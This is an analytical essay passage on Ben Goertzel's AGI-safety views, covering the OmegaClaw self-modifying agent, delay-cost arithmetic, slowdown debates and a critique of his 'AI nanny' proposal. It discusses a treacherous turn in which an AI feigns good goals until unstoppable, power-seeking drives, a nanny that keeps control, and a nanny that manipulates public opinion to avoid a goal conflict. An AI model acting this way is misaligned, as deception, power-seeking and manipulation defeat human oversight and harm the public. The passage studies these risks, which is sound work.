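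He returned to the problem in 2025 and met a similar obstacle. He told Shapira that a superintelligence with ample resources could simulate the effects of changing its code and reject changes that threatened its goals. A system at about human level could not model itself or the world well enough to do this reliably, and Goertzel has no proof that its goals would stay stable. His mathematics is therefore least helpful for the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, which he considers the most dangerous.

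Goertzel instead proposes that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an AI nanny.

Goertzel's team has begun experiments of this kind with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a lasting memory and can rewrite its own code. It sometimes misunderstands what a user wants and does the wrong thing, and it has occasionally disabled itself. In response, the team had it test changes on a copy of itself first. This is a useful engineering lesson, but Goertzel says OmegaClaw is not intelligent enough to be dangerous in its own right, so the experiments reveal little about a system that is.

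Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn" explains why such lessons might not carry over. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave just as one with good goals would, until it is strong enough that people can no longer stop it. Goertzel answered that researchers could use simulations and less intelligent AIs to find out when such turns happen. They might well learn something, but they cannot learn how well a stronger AI would deceive them by studying one too weak to do it.

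Researchers have since gained far more capable systems to study, but many of the people who build them are still worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

Their warning suggests that experiments have not yet produced the solid theory Goertzel hoped for, but theoretical work alone has not done better. Goertzel says that he and the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both found that the mathematics works best for systems with almost unlimited computing power and is little help in understanding systems that people can build.

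### What a year's delay would cost

Goertzel's most emotional argument against waiting is that people die in the meantime. He expects advanced AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend life, so in 2010 he told those who would hold it back over speculative fears, "you're killing my grandma".

A rough calculation, which is not Goertzel's, shows how much this argument can bear. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AGI would prevent every one of those deaths, and count only people now alive. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. Other assumptions give lower thresholds:

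| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents every death, and only people now alive count | 0.76 points |
| AGI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AGI gives each person it saves 10 more years, while extinction costs everyone 40 | 0.19 points |
| AGI prevents every death, and 82 billion future people count too | 0.07 points |

Goertzel could reply that AGI would also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. If these dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AGI eliminated that risk, every threshold would rise by about 0.1 points. This would make little difference at the top of the table but would more than double the figure at the bottom.

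Whether researchers could achieve such a cut in a year depends on the size of the risk and on how they use the time. If AGI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, they would need to remove about a thirteenth of the risk. When Shapira asked Goertzel for his estimate of the chance of doom, Goertzel said "π percent", as a joke about how little anyone can know. At that level, researchers would need to remove about a quarter of the risk, which is much harder.

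In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches conclusions closer to Goertzel's than their earlier dispute would suggest. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

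That figure does not count against a short delay. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, waiting is often best if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. An earlier launch is better if safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because a short wait is enough. In many cases he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. This resembles Goertzel's plan to build, study and then decide, and it also requires developers who can stop at the right moment.

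In his new paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He notes that when he counted future generations in earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Would anyone agree to slow down?

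Goertzel has long argued that nobody could enforce a delay, even if one were worthwhile. At the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, he said that people need only a rough intuition to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or "a lot of hysteria". In his 2015 review he added that halting all dangerous technologies would take a global police state, which probably wouldn't work. He argued that governments already struggled to control nuclear weapons, which require special materials and have few uses outside war, and that AGI would be much more useful commercially.

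The comparison now supports Goertzel less well, because the strongest AI systems depend on specialised chips and enormous data centres, which inspectors could find more easily than a programmer with a laptop. If Hyperon eventually runs on ordinary computers, as he hopes, his point will be stronger again.

Support for slowing down has also grown inside the companies that build AI. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay as keenly as Goertzel does. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for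 AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

Amodei wants a slower pace, not a ban, and expects progress to still seem fast. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reports that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Goertzel predicted that governments would not ban AGI, and so far they have not, but slowing down has won serious support even without an ironclad argument.

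In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, dated 14 September, Goertzel (2026) gave Amodei's side more credit than he had once given the Singularity Institute. He wrote that they were practical people working on real systems, and that much of what they said about risk and inadequate care was reasonable. But he objected that their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. He traced this to a conflict evolution left in everyone between looking after oneself and serving the group, and to the flattering stories people tell themselves about how well they manage that conflict. He saw the same mixture in the rivalry between the United States and China and, to some extent, in himself.

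Mixed motives are a reason to examine the terms of a slowdown closely, since an agreement among the leading companies could protect them from competitors, but they don't show that slowing down is a mistake. Goertzel also has an interest in the outcome. Earlier in the year, he told Shapira that he would rather speed up all AI research than slow it down, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI first. His 2010 plan also allowed for a pause if early systems turned out to be risky. Some of the people who build today's systems have now studied them and concluded that they are risky, but the employees acknowledge in their statement that the world still lacks the tools to slow every leading developer at once.

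## Why did Goertzel also propose an AI nanny to delay the Singularity?

Less than a year after he attacked the Scary Idea, Goertzel suggested delaying the Singularity in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). People would build an AI somewhat more intelligent than themselves and have it police dangerous technology for up to 200 years. Meanwhile, they would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about safely, and the nanny would then give up control.

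Goertzel came to the idea because the other plans seemed worse to him. Kurzweil wanted people to give up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel thought government regulators were too slow to manage this. The technology critics Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted people to give up much more, but Goertzel expected that China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States stopped work on AI. Yudkowsky's Friendly superintelligence would solve the problem, but nobody knew how to build one.

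Goertzel disliked his own conclusion. He wrote that the nanny idea "irritates me" and that he wanted "the full-on Singularity yesterday". He compared the nanny to government, which he also resented but thought people needed because armed gangs would take over without it.

Goertzel took the idea to philosophers in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. The paper responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that AI far beyond human level will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a "motivational defeater". In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators, he explains that this means a lack of interest in creating more intelligent successors, or a decision not to. Goertzel answered that such a defeater could arise if people deliberately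 built a nanny. His paper also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever, an outcome he had called undesirable in the essay.

### What the nanny would be told to do

Goertzel's nanny would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world, online and off. It would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. It would have explicit goals and choose whichever actions it calculated would serve them best. The goals would tell it to:

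- leave its preprogrammed goals alone
- avoid raising its own intelligence rapidly
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food and housing
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
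- stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals

The AI nanny's goal of abolishing disease and death addresses Goertzel's complaint that delay leads to deaths. If the nanny worked, people would get the cures first and the Singularity later, so he could tell anyone frustrated by a long wait that patience is a virtue.

Goertzel describes all this as a simplified sketch and the figure of 200 years as arbitrary. The nanny must not raise its intelligence *rapidly*, but it could still do so slowly. If its abilities grew by 2% a year, they would be about 52 times greater after 200 years. The nanny might also start out more capable than "mildly" suggests, since he imagines it as far above humans as humans are above apes.

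### The five premises

Goertzel rests his case on five premises:

1. People cannot in practice halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a positive Singularity.
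5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The first two premises imply that the danger will keep growing. The third implies that people need something more capable than themselves to police it. The fourth implies that they should not wait for a Friendly superintelligence, and the fifth implies that whatever they build must eventually give up control. Goertzel concludes that trying to build a nanny is probably a good idea.

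Goertzel argues by elimination, so his argument depends on whether he has considered every option. For example, governments might be able to delay the Singularity without a nanny by inspecting data centres. His premises also don't establish that a nanny would be safe. Goertzel accepts this, and says the important question is whether a nanny would be better than the alternatives.

### Is a nanny much easier to build?

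Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed the fourth premise. According to LessWrong's summary of their paper, they argued that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. In both cases the builders have to express what they want precisely enough, get the AI to pursue only that, and remain able to correct it when they turn out to be wrong.

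Goertzel had already heard a more extreme version of this objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, and found it "wholly implausible". A self-improving AI must keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, and its builders must predict the behaviour of something vastly more intelligent than they are. A nanny whose intelligence stays roughly constant avoids the first problem and reduces the second. He called building one "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

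He is right that this removes a hard problem, perhaps the hardest one. But the nanny would presumably be intelligent enough to redesign itself, and only its goals would stop it, so its builders would have to get those goals right before they could rely on the limit. They would also have trouble checking their work. When someone asked how the nanny could recognise a technology more intelligent than itself, Goertzel compared the nanny to a bright person supervising a room full of chimps. The same comparison suggests that people would be poor supervisors of the nanny.

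Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, conclude that an AI as far above humans as humans are above apes would be exactly as hard to control as any other strong AI. They think weaker versions might be safer, such as a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI, or a group of narrow AIs that act as police. The difficulty is finding a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. So the fourth premise is probably true as Goertzel words it, but the nanny he describes is too powerful to get much of the benefit.

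The difficulty of building a nanny also depends on the kind of AGI people start with. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to turn a design with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, into a nanny. He expected more trouble with a close copy of the brain whose designers did not understand well how it worked. Today's leading AI systems are not copies of the brain, but their developers have a similar problem, because nobody can read a large neural network's goals from its weights. By Goertzel's reasoning, a nanny would be harder to build from these systems than from a design like OpenCog.

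Chalmers raised a different problem, which remains even if the fourth premise is true. Goertzel compares the nanny with a Friendly superintelligence, but the nanny's builders would be racing against people making ordinary AI. An ordinary AI is much easier to build than a nanny of the same intelligence, because it doesn't need the safeguards or a connection to the world's cameras and robots. By the time a nanny was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent AI that the nanny could not restrain. Chalmers thought an enormous, coordinated worldwide project might avoid this, but he doubted it was feasible, and a single breakaway group could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

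Building the nanny in time would be even harder if superintelligence follows human-level AGI within months, as Goertzel now expects. Its builders would have only those months to turn an AGI into a nanny, test it and install it around the world, unless they could persuade everyone else to stop.

### Who installs it, and what if they get it wrong?

Goertzel thought one group could install an AI nanny on its own, or the most powerful governments could do it by cooperating far more closely than they did in 2011. He found both conceivable, and expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks. That leaves open how to install one peacefully. Turchin and colleagues think a nanny may require a world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. They also warn that a country that learned a rival was building an AI to suppress all others might attack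 first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

The builders might also hide an override that made the nanny obey them alone. Goertzel replied that this would endanger them, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But honest builders would face the same danger unless they could prove there was no password. His other suggestion, an open, international and democratic project, is a better answer because outsiders could look for an override. This search would work best if the nanny consisted mostly of code that people can read.

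Goertzel called the risk that the nanny would misread its goals a tough problem without a perfect solution. The nanny would be instructed to be open to the possibility that it had made a mistake, but he admitted that it might misread that instruction too. He advised people to "get a feel for its realities" before giving it much power. That is sensible, but a nanny on trial has far less power than one that runs the world, and might behave differently. Another objection was that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, when nobody could undo the mistake. His entire reply was "Oops." He concedes both objections and relies on his claim that the alternatives are worse.

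He gave a fuller answer to the fear that the nanny would become a dictator. He argued that the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for selfish ones. This addresses the worry that the nanny would grow greedy as a person might, but it fits awkwardly with his claim to Muehlhauser the following year that minds tend to drift away from stupid goals. The nanny's limits on changing itself might prevent some of this drift, but he doesn't explain why they would be enough.

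An AI could also seek power without being greedy. Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to AIs competing with rough equals, while the nanny would have no equals. But resources help with almost any goal, so an AI has a reason to gather them even without rivals. In Goertzel's sketch, the nanny has most of the world's power from the start, and its orders to stop threats to its mission give it a reason to keep that power.

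However, an AI that protects its goals would also protect its duty to hand over control. But that duty is to hand over to a more intelligent AI, the technology most likely to threaten the nanny's mission. Goertzel doesn't specify in his sketch when the nanny should stop preventing such an AI and start making way for it, nor does he require the successor to be friendly. He suggested that people could launch the nanny again if nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years, but they could do so only if it had left them able to choose.

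### A popular technology that the nanny fears

Two of the nanny's goals could conflict. Suppose, for example, that researchers develop a brain implant that makes people much better at science, and 80% of the population wants it. The nanny calculates that people with implants might build an AI that could overpower it. One goal requires it to prevent technologies that threaten its mission, but another strongly inhibits it from acting against a large majority, and Goertzel's list does not rank the two.

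A strict ranking would resolve conflicts between the nanny's mission and the majority's wishes, but either order has a serious drawback. If protecting the mission always comes first, the majority loses its say whenever the nanny sees a threat, which is when people would most need a say. Putting the majority first would require the nanny to allow any dangerous technology that becomes popular enough.

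The builders could give the goals weights instead. Suppose the nanny assigns a penalty of 100 to the loss of its mission and 10 to acting against a strong majority, and that a ban would remove the risk completely. If it estimates a 5% chance that the implant leads to its defeat, allowing the implant has an expected penalty of 5, which is less than the 10 for a ban, so it allows the implant. At 15%, the expected penalty is 15, so it bans the implant. The threshold is 10%. If the builders had set the penalty for defying the majority at 30, the threshold would be 30%. The builders' choice of one number could therefore decide what billions of people may do for two centuries. The public would also struggle to challenge the risk estimate, because the nanny is more intelligent than they are.

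The nanny could avoid the conflict by persuading people that they don't want the implant. It would control teaching robots and might know more about each person than any government ever has. If support fell far enough, a ban would no longer go against a strong majority. The instruction to stay open-minded doesn't clearly rule this out, because the nanny would not have misunderstood either goal.

### Can a nanny fit with rapid, open development?

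The nanny proposal is easier to reconcile with speed than with openness. Building a nanny requires advanced AGI, so Goertzel could consistently want people to reach AGI quickly and then pause before superintelligence. His 2010 plan postponed the decision about whether to build a nanny until people had studied early AGIs. He likewise presented the 2011 essay as a "call to brains" to analyse the idea and look for alternatives.

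Openness is harder to preserve. If the nanny's builders publish their code, a rival can copy it without the safeguards, let the copy improve itself and launch a Singularity first. If they keep the last steps secret, outsiders cannot check for a hidden override. Once in power, the nanny would also have to stop people from freely developing more advanced AGI, since that could threaten its mission.

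An AI nanny would also give one system more power than any human elite has had, although Goertzel otherwise wants to spread power. Goertzel and Pitt expected that governments would find it nearly impossible to monitor AGI development, partly because nobody has a rigorous test that separates narrow AI from early AGI. This helps explain why Goertzel thought the job needed a superhuman AI. But even a superhuman AI would have to decide which research to forbid, and people would have to accept its decisions.

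Goertzel does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, but much of what he has said since counts against it. In his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, he blamed many of the feared dangers of AI on designs that maximise rewards. The nanny would not necessarily maximise rewards, but it would choose the actions it calculates will best achieve a fixed set of goals.

In his 2026 debate with Shapira, Goertzel described a choice between many groups around the world, each with its own human-level AGI, and a few leaders such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, each controlling a large one. He called a benevolent, democratic world government that sets the pace of AI a pleasant idea for science fiction, and did not see how geopolitics could produce one in the next few years. He also said that fixing one society's 2026 values in a very powerful system would risk "bizarre failure modes"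 and was not really feasible. A nanny with fixed goals might avoid some of those failures if it listened to people who thought it had misread its goals, but it would still be forbidden to change them.
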